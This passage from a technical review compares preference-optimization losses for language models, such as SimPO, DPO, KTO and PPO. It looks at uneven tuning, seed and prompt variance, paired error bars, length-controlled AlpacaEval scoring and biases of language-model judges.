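| SLiC-HF | 16 | 64 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 12 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 4 | 16 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| CPO | 3 | 12 | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| KTO | 3 | 12 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
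| ORPO | 4 | 16 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| R-DPO | 12 | 48 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 12 | 48 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

(A more detailed table in the same paper assigns the Llama 3 Base scores of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO to one another. The scores of DPO and SimPO there are unaffected.)

Meng and colleagues concluded that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches". Its lead on this measure is consistent, at 3.6 to 4.8 points over the runner-up and 3.8 to 6.4 over DPO. Its results are less uniform on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts. SimPO beat DPO there by 6.2, 4.7, 7.5 and 1.2 points, but CPO beat SimPO in the Mistral Instruct setting (22.6% to 21.0%). Meng and colleagues note that CPO's answers were about 50% longer and that Arena-Hard does not correct for length. The same objection applies to SimPO's largest lead over DPO,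 in the Llama 3 Base setting, where its answers were 25% longer than DPO's.

The evidence for the word "significantly" is weaker. For each trained model, the paper gives a standard deviation of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, between 0.7 and 1.4 points, and a 95% interval for Arena-Hard. These figures don't include variation between training runs, and Meng and colleagues report no significance test comparing the losses.

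The SimPO paper also reports that many variants of DPO show no advantage over it. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, RRHF, SLiC-HF, IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO all score below DPO in every setting. Apart from SimPO itself, only R-DPO beats DPO, in three settings out of four and by at most 2.3 points. But the ranking depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, DPO came seventh of the nine losses in the Mistral Instruct setting.

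Two of the baselines also differed from their original recipes. Meng and colleagues trained KTO with a different optimizer from the one its inventors used. ORPO can start from a raw model, but they started it from a fine-tuned one because this gave better results.

### Which part of SimPO matters

An ablation removes or changes one component of a method to measure that component's effect. Meng and colleagues ran ablations of SimPO in the two Mistral settings, and later added SimPO's components to DPO. The scores are again length-controlled win rates.

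| Version | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with a margin of zero | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 | 23.0 |

Length normalization is clearly essential to SimPO, because without it SimPO falls well below DPO. Shorter answers can't fully explain the drop, since in the Mistral Instruct setting the version without normalization wrote only slightly shorter answers on AlpacaEval 2 than full SimPO did, yet scored 13 points lower. The margin has a smaller effect, and its 1.2 points in the same setting could easily be noise.

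DPO with length normalization almost matches SimPO in the Mistral Base setting, so most of SimPO's lead there may have little to do with dropping the reference model. In the Mistral Instruct setting, the same change lowers DPO's score by five points. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because UltraFeedback has a strong length bias, while the preferred and rejected answers in the Instruct pairs have similar lengths. They also argue that an extra margin doesn't help DPO because the reference model already gives each pair a margin of $\beta\log m_0(y_w) - \beta\log m_0(y_l)$. Both explanations are plausible, but each rests on two settings with no repeated runs.

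### How much tuning each loss received

A larger hyperparameter grid than DPO's did not guarantee a high score. R-DPO had as many combinations as SimPO and SLiC-HF had more, but R-DPO barely improved on DPO and SLiC-HF did worse. Luck alone is also unlikely to explain SimPO's lead over DPO, which was at least 3.8 points. If the two losses were equally good, the best of 48 independent tries would beat the best of 12 by that much on average only if the tries had a standard deviation above 6 points.

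SimPO's best margin was 1.6 in the Mistral Base setting and 0.3 in the Mistral Instruct setting. These are the two ends of the grid, so SimPO seems to have benefited from a wide grid. DPO's values of $\beta$ were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the table does not show what a finer or wider grid would have added. Meng and colleagues say they report each baseline's best performance, but they describe no separate set of prompts for choosing it.

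The choice of decoding temperature favoured DPO. In both Llama 3 settings, Meng and colleagues used the temperature that had worked best with DPO. The Mistral temperatures came from two earlier models that were trained with DPO. If SimPO works best at another temperature, its lead is larger than the table shows.

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 Instruct comparison, using a stronger scoring model to choose the preference pairs. SimPO's length-corrected score was 53.7% and DPO's was 48.2%, but without the correction they tied at 47.5%. On Arena-Hard, IPO scored 36.6%, SimPO 36.5% and DPO 35.2%. The researchers had set SimPO's $\beta$ to 10 and its margin to 3, both far outside the original grid, so they had tuned it more than before, by an amount they didn't state. They concluded that the differences between algorithms shrink when the starting model and the data are good.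 The better scoring model alone had raised DPO's length-corrected score by 7.9 points, more than SimPO's lead over DPO in any of the original settings.

The learning rate mattered even more. Halving it from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ lowered SimPO's score from 53.7% to 44.6%, below DPO's 48.2%. But SimPO training at the higher rate also reduced the model's accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 78.5% to 57.4%, while training at the lower rate reduced it only to 77.0%. DPO lost accuracy in mathematics too, so neither loss was simply better.

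Some evidence comes from human votes instead of a language-model judge. A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, while the original ranked 36th. This supports the claim that SimPO training improved Gemma 2, but it doesn't show that DPO would have improved it less, because the published comparison is with the original model.

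### Repeated answers and repeated training in recent papers

Three papers from 2026 report results over several seeds, but the seeds don't all refer to the same thing. Suppose that training luck has variance $\sigma_t^2$ and decoding luck has variance $\sigma_d^2$. If a researcher trains a model $T$ times and has each trained model answer the benchmark $D$ times, the variance of the average score on those prompts is

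$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{TD}$$

Sampling more answers from one model reduces only the variance from decoding. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points from training and 0.9 from decoding, the spread among five sets of answers from one model gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which leaves out the variation from training. As an estimate of the recipe's average performance, the mean score has a standard error of about 1.55 points. Five training runs with one set of answers each would reduce it to about 0.8.

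Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) introduce a loss called RePO in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. RePO treats a preference as a judgement about how far each answer falls short of the best available course of action. They report "consistent performance gains" on human-preference and mathematics benchmarks with small Qwen3 models. They trained one model per loss and, for mathematics, sampled answers with five seeds, giving a standard deviation and a 95% interval for each score. They rightly describe the results as robust to variation from sampling, but the intervals can't show whether RePO would win again after retraining.

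The means in that analysis also favour KTO more often than the overall claim suggests. On the 4-billion-parameter model, KTO beat both versions of RePO on four of five mathematics benchmarks. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model it led on three, though on one of them it beat RePO by only 0.1 points.

The tuning was also uneven. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues searched for hyperparameters only for RePO, and gave it a learning rate ten times as high as the baselines'. They wanted to isolate the effect of the loss from extensive tuning of each method, but their comparison mixes the effects of the loss and the learning rate. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, halving the learning rate lowered SimPO's score by nine points.

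Their results on AlpacaEval 2 conflict with older ones. KTO beat DPO by 11 points on the smaller Qwen3 model and by 19 on the larger, whereas Meng and colleagues found that KTO scored below DPO in all four settings. The two papers used different models, data and tuning, so readers can't tell from them why the results differ.

The graded-preference captioning paper, by contrast, repeated the training itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained models to describe limb movements in videos. Their loss, GM-DPO, adds a margin to DPO that grows with the severity of the error in the rejected caption, and it gives severe errors more weight. They trained three starting models with five losses and three seeds each, changing both the order of the data and the other random choices. They then compared GM-DPO with DPO run by run, on a scale from −100 to 100:

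| Starting model | Gain in each of three runs | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.12, 1.83, 2.11 | 2.02 | 1.61 to 2.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.41, 3.80, 2.99 | 3.40 | 2.39 to 4.41 |
| LLaVA-2 8B | 2.57, 2.67, 2.90 | 2.71 | 2.29 to 3.13 |

With only three pairs, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of the usual 2, and it still excludes zero for every model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that three runs can't confirm the assumption that the differences are normally distributed, and that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result is good evidence that GM-DPO beats DPO on this benchmark, as the two methods were configured.

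Wang and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence about how well each loss can perform when tuned. They list one fixed configuration per loss and describe no hyperparameter search for the baselines. They also added a supervised fine-tuning term to every loss. Meng and colleagues had found that the same kind of term lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO with the added term still beat DPO on average, but only by 1.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points. GM-DPO had a further advantage, because its severity labels follow the same grading scheme as the benchmark.

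*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) also used three training seeds. Its method, CU-DPO, prompts a model to solve each mathematics problem with eight different strategies, and a judge scores every solution between 0 and 1. Training first teaches the model to choose a good strategy and then to carry it out well. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 69.8% with CU-DPO and 65.3% with ordinary DPO, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.3 and 0.4 points. The gain is not evidence for a new loss, because CU-DPO changes the training pairs and the order of training but keeps DPO's loss.

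Mohsin and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for all 21 comparisons with DPO, which cover seven models and three benchmarks. With three pairs of runs, that requires a t-statistic of about 100. For a lead of 4.5 points, the three differences between paired runs would need a standard deviation below 0.08 points. Each method's own scores varied several times as much, so the scores of paired runs would have had to rise and fall almost exactly together. Mohsin and colleagues also report that the untrained DeepSeek-R1 model scored 64.2% in what they describe as one deterministic evaluation on 150 problems, but 96 correct answers would give 64.0% and 97 would give 64.7%.

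If the reported averages and standard deviations are right, the lead is still far too large to be seed noise, whatever the exact p-value. But every run was tested on the same 150 problems. With that many problems, a score near 68% has a standard error of almost 4 points from the choice of problems, and more training runs would not reduce it.

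## Error bars for scores given by a language-model judge, since 2023

Scores depend on the benchmark's prompts and on who or what grades the answers, however many times researchers repeat the training. Most claims about preference losses rest on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, three benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. Adding prompts makes a score depend less on which ones were chosen, but it can't remove a bias that the judge shows on every prompt.

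### How judgments become scores

For each prompt, the judge in AlpacaEval 2 returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a prompt with a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a win.

Arena-Hard uses an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, count a tie with that baseline as half a win. MT-Bench needs no baseline answer, because its score is the average of the judge's ratings.

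The raw AlpacaEval win rate is easy to inflate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the first instruction and 64.3% with the second. They therefore estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's, using a logistic regression:

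$$P(\text{win on prompt } x) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The middle term is the effect of length, where $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and $\psi$ describes how strongly this affects the tested model's chances.

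Dubois and colleagues first estimated $\gamma_x$ for every prompt using all the models on the leaderboard together. They then held those values fixed and fitted $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change older scores. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over the 805 prompts with the length term set to zero. If the other terms add up to −1.4 on a prompt and length adds 0.5, removing the length term lowers the predicted chance of a win from 29% to 20%.

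With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the p-value for that improvement was 0.07. The adjustment lowered the scores of some models trained with preference losses. A Mistral model trained with DPO dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%, and one trained with KTO dropped from 33.2% to 29.7%.

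The regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If training with a loss makes a model write more where readers need more, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement.

### Pairing the answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error of an average score is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. If every prompt is a win or a loss, a win rate of 40% has a standard error of 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 2.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500. If the judge gives probabilities instead, the scores vary less, so the standard error is somewhat smaller. On MT-Bench's 80 questions, ratings with a standard deviation of 2 would give a standard error of 0.22, about twice the differences that Meng and colleagues suspected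 were noise.

A length-controlled win rate comes from a fitted regression, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. An analyst can instead resample the prompts with replacement, refit the regression each time and measure how much the win rate varies.

Comparing two models calls for the standard error of their difference. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two scores on prompt $i$. The average of $n$ independent differences has $1/n$ of the variance of a single difference, and expanding that variance gives

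$$\text{Var}(\bar a - \bar b) = \frac{\text{Var}(a_i - b_i)}{n} = \frac{\text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)}{n}$$

Treating the two scores as independent leaves out their covariance, which is usually positive because both models are more likely to beat the baseline on a prompt it answered badly. In the invented example below, both models answer all 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and each cell shows the number of prompts.

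| | B beats the baseline | B loses to the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 101 | 76 | 177 |
| A loses to the baseline | 52 | 576 | 628 |
| Total | 153 | 652 | 805 |

A's win rate is 22.0% and B's is 19.0%. The per-prompt scores have variances of 0.172 and 0.154, so if they are treated as independent, the 3.0-point gap has a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.0 to 6.9. When the scores are paired by prompt, the difference is 1 on 76 prompts, −1 on 52 and 0 on the rest. The variance of these differences is $128/805 - 0.030^2 = 0.158$, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 0.2 to 5.7. Pairing therefore makes the gap significant with the same prompts. The gap is also significant under McNemar's test, with a statistic of 4.1 against a threshold of 3.84.

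The scores in this example have a correlation of about 0.5, which halves the variance. (Miller's own illustration gives a reduction of only a third for that correlation, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

Readers of a published table usually can't do this calculation, because it needs the score on every prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a substitute based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.5. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so the rule is only a reasonable guess for win rates.

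### Sampling more answers

A model's score on a prompt depends partly on which answer it happened to produce. Wang calls this variation prediction noise, and the variation that comes from the choice of prompts data noise. The two variances add up to the total. If a researcher samples $K$ answers per prompt and averages their scores, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{data variance} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{K}\right)$$

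Miller works through a case in which the probability of success is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one halves the total variance, and sampling more can remove at most two thirds of it.

Extra answers per prompt help more in a paired comparison. Pairing cancels much of the data noise, since similar models tend to do badly on the same prompts, but it doesn't reduce the prediction noise, which extra answers reduce. Wang found that prediction noise usually made up most of the noise left after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% typically need a gap of 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and 8 points with it. With pairing and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

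Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting for randomness in decoding. In the same example, a temperature of zero turns every success probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0. The prediction noise disappears, but the data variance triples to 1/4, which extra answers cannot reduce. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what programs do. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

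Some researchers measure only the variation between repeated answers and present it as the total uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' intervals for RePO, for example, do not account for how the results might differ on other mathematics problems of the same kind.

### Related prompts and small benchmarks

All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Many benchmarks break the assumption by asking several questions about one text or translating one question into several languages. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

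$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{clusters}}\left(\sum_{i \text{ in cluster}} (s_i - \bar s)\right)^2$$

If a model does well on a whole cluster of related questions, its scores there deviate from its mean in the same direction, and the sum of the deviations is large. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, so the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. For one Anthropic model, the ordinary standard error on MGSM was 0.86 points and the clustered one 1.62. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 texts, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. To compare two models, an analyst replaces each score $s_i$ with $a_i - b_i$, the difference between the two models' scores on question $i$.

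AlpacaEval 2 draws its prompts from five older collections. Five clusters are too few for this formula to be reliable, but reporting the gap separately for each collection would at least show whether the whole gap comes from one of them.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to assuming that the average score is roughly normally distributed. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval only if that assumption holds, which the central limit theorem (CLT) guarantees for large samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

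Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single score, and Bayesian intervals for small clustered or paired data sets. Their simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the true scores were drawn from the same distribution that those methods use as a prior. In tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as intervals based on the normal approximation.

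For a win rate on the whole of AlpacaEval 2, the normal and Wilson intervals are almost the same. At a win rate of 20%, the 95% normal interval is 17.2% to 22.8% and the Wilson interval is 17.4% to 22.9%. The difference is larger for MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, and for results on a subset of prompts.

### What a published standard error leaves out

The standard error published with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate is calculated from the spread of the 805 scores. It includes variation from the choice of prompts and, because each score depends on one sampled answer and one judgment, random variation in the answers and judgments. It treats the trained model, the judge and the judge's instructions as fixed, so it leaves out variation from the training seed, the tuning and the choice of judge.

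The error left out can be larger than the error the paper reports. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, the standard error of A's three-point lead over B rises from 1.4 to $\sqrt{1.4^2 + 2\times 1.5^2} = 2.5$ points. The 95% interval for the difference between the recipes then runs from −2 to 8 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that a confidence interval based on one judge and one version of its instructions can be too narrow. Three language models judged 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena under five versions of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. With 100 matches, a 95% interval from a single combination contained this average reasonably often, but with 2,000 it did so only 78% of the time, because more data made the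 interval narrower without moving it closer to the average. The average is not the same as human opinion, but it matched individual human votes more often than a single judge did (72.5% against 67.0% when the judges used a rating scale).

### Biases that more prompts don't remove

AlpacaEval 2 handles order effects by choosing at random which answer the judge reads first. A judge that favours the first answer then helps every model equally often, but it still pulls win rates toward 50% and narrows the gaps between models. Suppose that on a fifth of prompts the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Each model wins half of those prompts, so true win rates of 22% and 19% become 27.6% and 25.2%, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. Judging every pair in both orders removes the random variation that comes from assigning the order, but the gap still shrinks.

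Judges may also favour stylistic features such as lists, and the length adjustment corrects for this only to the extent that those features correlate with length. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding such features to the regression, which works for known biases.

A judge may also prefer its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. Each row gives one judge's win rates for the four tested models:

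| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

As a judge, Claude 3 Opus gave itself a higher score than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, and gave the other three models lower scores than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral Large scored every model higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, with the largest increase for itself. Still, all three judges ranked the models in the same order, which Dubois and colleagues found reassuring.

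This is less reassuring for preference losses, whose scores are much closer together. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 10.9 points with one judge, 3.8 with another and 5.4 with the third. If judges disagree that much about a gap of three or four points between two losses, they could easily disagree about which loss is better.

Something like this may have happened to SimPO. Pang and colleagues generated new answers with the models that Meng and colleagues had released, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table compares the length-controlled win rates.

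| Setting | DPO, original | SimPO, original | DPO, GPT-4.1 as judge | SimPO, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3 Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 19.5 | 24.7 |

DPO now leads in both Base settings, by 0.8 points with Mistral, which is well within the noise, and by 2.6 points with Llama 3, which is borderline. SimPO's original leads of 6.4 and 3.8 points have disappeared, although the trained models are the same. The new judge may not be the only cause, because the answers were also new. On MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 still rated SimPO slightly above DPO in both Base settings.

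Messing also measured how much judges contribute to the total error. On 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences in the average strictness of three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score. Disagreement about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the judge's instructions on its own for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

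That 43.8% overstates the problem for a comparison of two losses. If one judge scores both models, its general strictness largely cancels. What remains is any tendency to favour one of the models, which Messing's analysis doesn't estimate. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the gap between judges, $s_d^2$ the variance of the paired differences and $M$ the number of judges. Then, approximately,

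$$\text{variance of the measured gap} = \frac{s_d^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{M}$$

In the example with 805 prompts, a $\tau$ of 2 points raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.4. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 2.0, while adding two more judges would reduce it to 1.8. Someone who claims only that GPT-4 Turbo prefers A's answers can leave out $\tau$, but papers on preference losses usually claim more.

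Averaging over judges doesn't remove a bias they share, and the training data may introduce one. The preference pairs in the Base settings come from UltraFeedback, whose answers were rated by GPT-4, and a newer GPT-4 model then judged the results. Every loss was trained on the same ratings, so some of the benefit cancels. But a loss that fits the ratings more closely, including GPT-4's quirks, gains more from a related judge than it would from people. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company, so the new scores don't show how much this matters. A judge from another developer would be a better check, and human votes would be better still.

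### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small set of human judgments can reveal how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $q_1$ be the share of true wins that the judge recognizes, $q_0$ the share of true losses that it recognizes, and $p$ the win rate it reports. The corrected win rate is

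$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7. A model that people prefer on 20% of prompts gets a reported win rate of $0.9\times 20\% + 0.3\times 80\% = 42\%$, which the formula corrects to 20%. A second model with a true rate of 24% gets a reported rate of 44.4%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the models from 4 points to 2.4 but keep them in the right order.

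The order can change if the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose two models both truly win 20% of the time, but the judge recognizes only 65% of the second model's losses, perhaps because its bad answers look thorough. The second model's reported win rate is then 46%, 4 points above the first's, even though their true rates are equal. Correcting both scores with the same $q_0$ and $q_1$ would widen this false lead to almost 7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one set of human labels between models without a justification, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can make one model falsely appear better when the two are nearly tied.

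Separate labels for each model avoid that problem but give much less precise estimates. With 100 true wins and 100 true losses labelled, the corrected 20% in the example has a standard error of about 7 points, nearly all from uncertainty about $q_0$. Reducing the contribution from $q_0$ to 1 point would take about 3,700 labelled losses. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to six models on Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals had the right coverage but were 18 to 27 points wide.

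Prediction-powered inference is a simpler alternative. It takes the judge's average score over all prompts and adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the labelled ones. If the judge's win rate is 42% over all prompts, and on 100 labelled prompts it is 43% while the human one is 21%, the corrected rate is 20%. Lee and colleagues showed that this estimate is biased when the labelled answers have a different true win rate from the rest. Having people label the tested model's answers to a random subset of the benchmark's prompts avoids the bias.

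A researcher who is collecting human labels anyway could average them instead of using a judge. Lee and colleagues worked out which approach is more precise for the same number of labels. Even in the most favourable case, a true win rate of 50%, a judge that is equally good at recognizing wins and losses has to be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval data, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

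## PPO against DPO, and online against offline training, 2024 to 2026

DPO and PPO differ in both their loss and their training data. DPO usually learns offline, from a fixed set of labelled pairs of answers, often generated by other models. PPO learns online, from answers the model generates during training. In 2024 several groups reported that PPO beats DPO or that online training beats offline training. Researchers have found it harder to establish whether the loss or the data is responsible.

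### Why fresh answers might matter

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so it places no direct limit on any other answer. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, then

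$$\text{DPO loss} = \log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if the model produces the first answer 10% of the time and the unlabelled third answer 90% of the time. PPO's penalized objective rules this out because its best solution multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability.

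The example shows what the loss permits, which may not be what training produces. Real language models also give every answer some probability. But DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be bad.

Online training can correct this. If the model drifts towards a bad kind of answer, it soon generates examples, the reward model gives them low scores, and training makes them rarer. This works only if the reward model does give such answers low scores, and it may not, because it was trained on the same limited pairs.

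A model can train on its own newly generated answers without PPO. In online DPO, the model writes two answers to a prompt, a reward model or judge picks the better one, and the pair goes into the ordinary DPO loss. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds.

### PPO's wins in 2024

Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming, using models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. They do not mention repeating any training runs. The table shows some of their results.

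| Task and measure | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 7B: reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, 7B: safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, 7B: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, easiest problems, 34B: solved within five tries | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 34B: solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

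On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. A sign test that excludes the ties gives a p-value of about 0.2. Human raters preferred PPO's answer 45 times and DPO's 29 times, which gives a p-value of about 0.08.

The safety rows differ in training data as well as algorithm. PPO's figures come from training on the full data, while DPO's come from training after Xu and colleagues removed all pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. When PPO was also trained on the filtered data, its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, both below DPO's, although the two methods probably started from different fine-tuned models. When only the pairs with two unsafe answers were removed, PPO was ahead on both measures.

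The gaps are much larger on the programming tasks, where the reward was nearly perfect because it came from running test cases. But Xu and colleagues put more engineering into PPO. A basic version of PPO solved 18.0% of the easiest APPS problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Three changes, chiefly a larger batch size and a rescaling of the rewards, raised this to 44.4%. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate, tuned the batch size, and tried a few values of $\beta$ on two of the tasks. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests, where the model wrote meaningless code, looks more like a failed run than a measure of what DPO can do.

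Iterative DPO did poorly on APPS, but many of its training pairs contained only one fresh answer. The model often failed to write any correct program, and Xu and colleagues then used a solution from the data set as the preferred answer. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that fresh answers are enough.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two algorithms more evenly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with each algorithm on five preference data sets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used, and chose the hyperparameters for both algorithms through pilot experiments on two of the data sets.

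| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five data sets, by 0.7 points on average. A paired t-test on these leads gives a p-value of about 0.04, consistent with the significant result that Ivison and colleagues report. A signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with only five data sets. All five comparisons used the same starting model and, as far as the paper describes, one training run per score.

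The average combines gains and losses. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it led by 12 points. If safety were left out of the average, PPO would have lost to DPO on that data set.

The choice of preference data mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 data sets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

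### The same loss with and without fresh answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. They used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters, first to relabel four public preference data sets and later to judge the results on 2,048 prompts. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new answers generated during training.

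Most of the trained models had 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model, since either kind of training can go too far and lower the true win rate. Online training reached a higher peak on all four data sets, with larger gaps on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. Tang and colleagues plot the gaps as curves and call them statistically significant, but don't report a test. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gaps, because offline training had up to 18 combinations of hyperparameters, while online training had one fixed configuration, tuned on the summarization task in earlier work.

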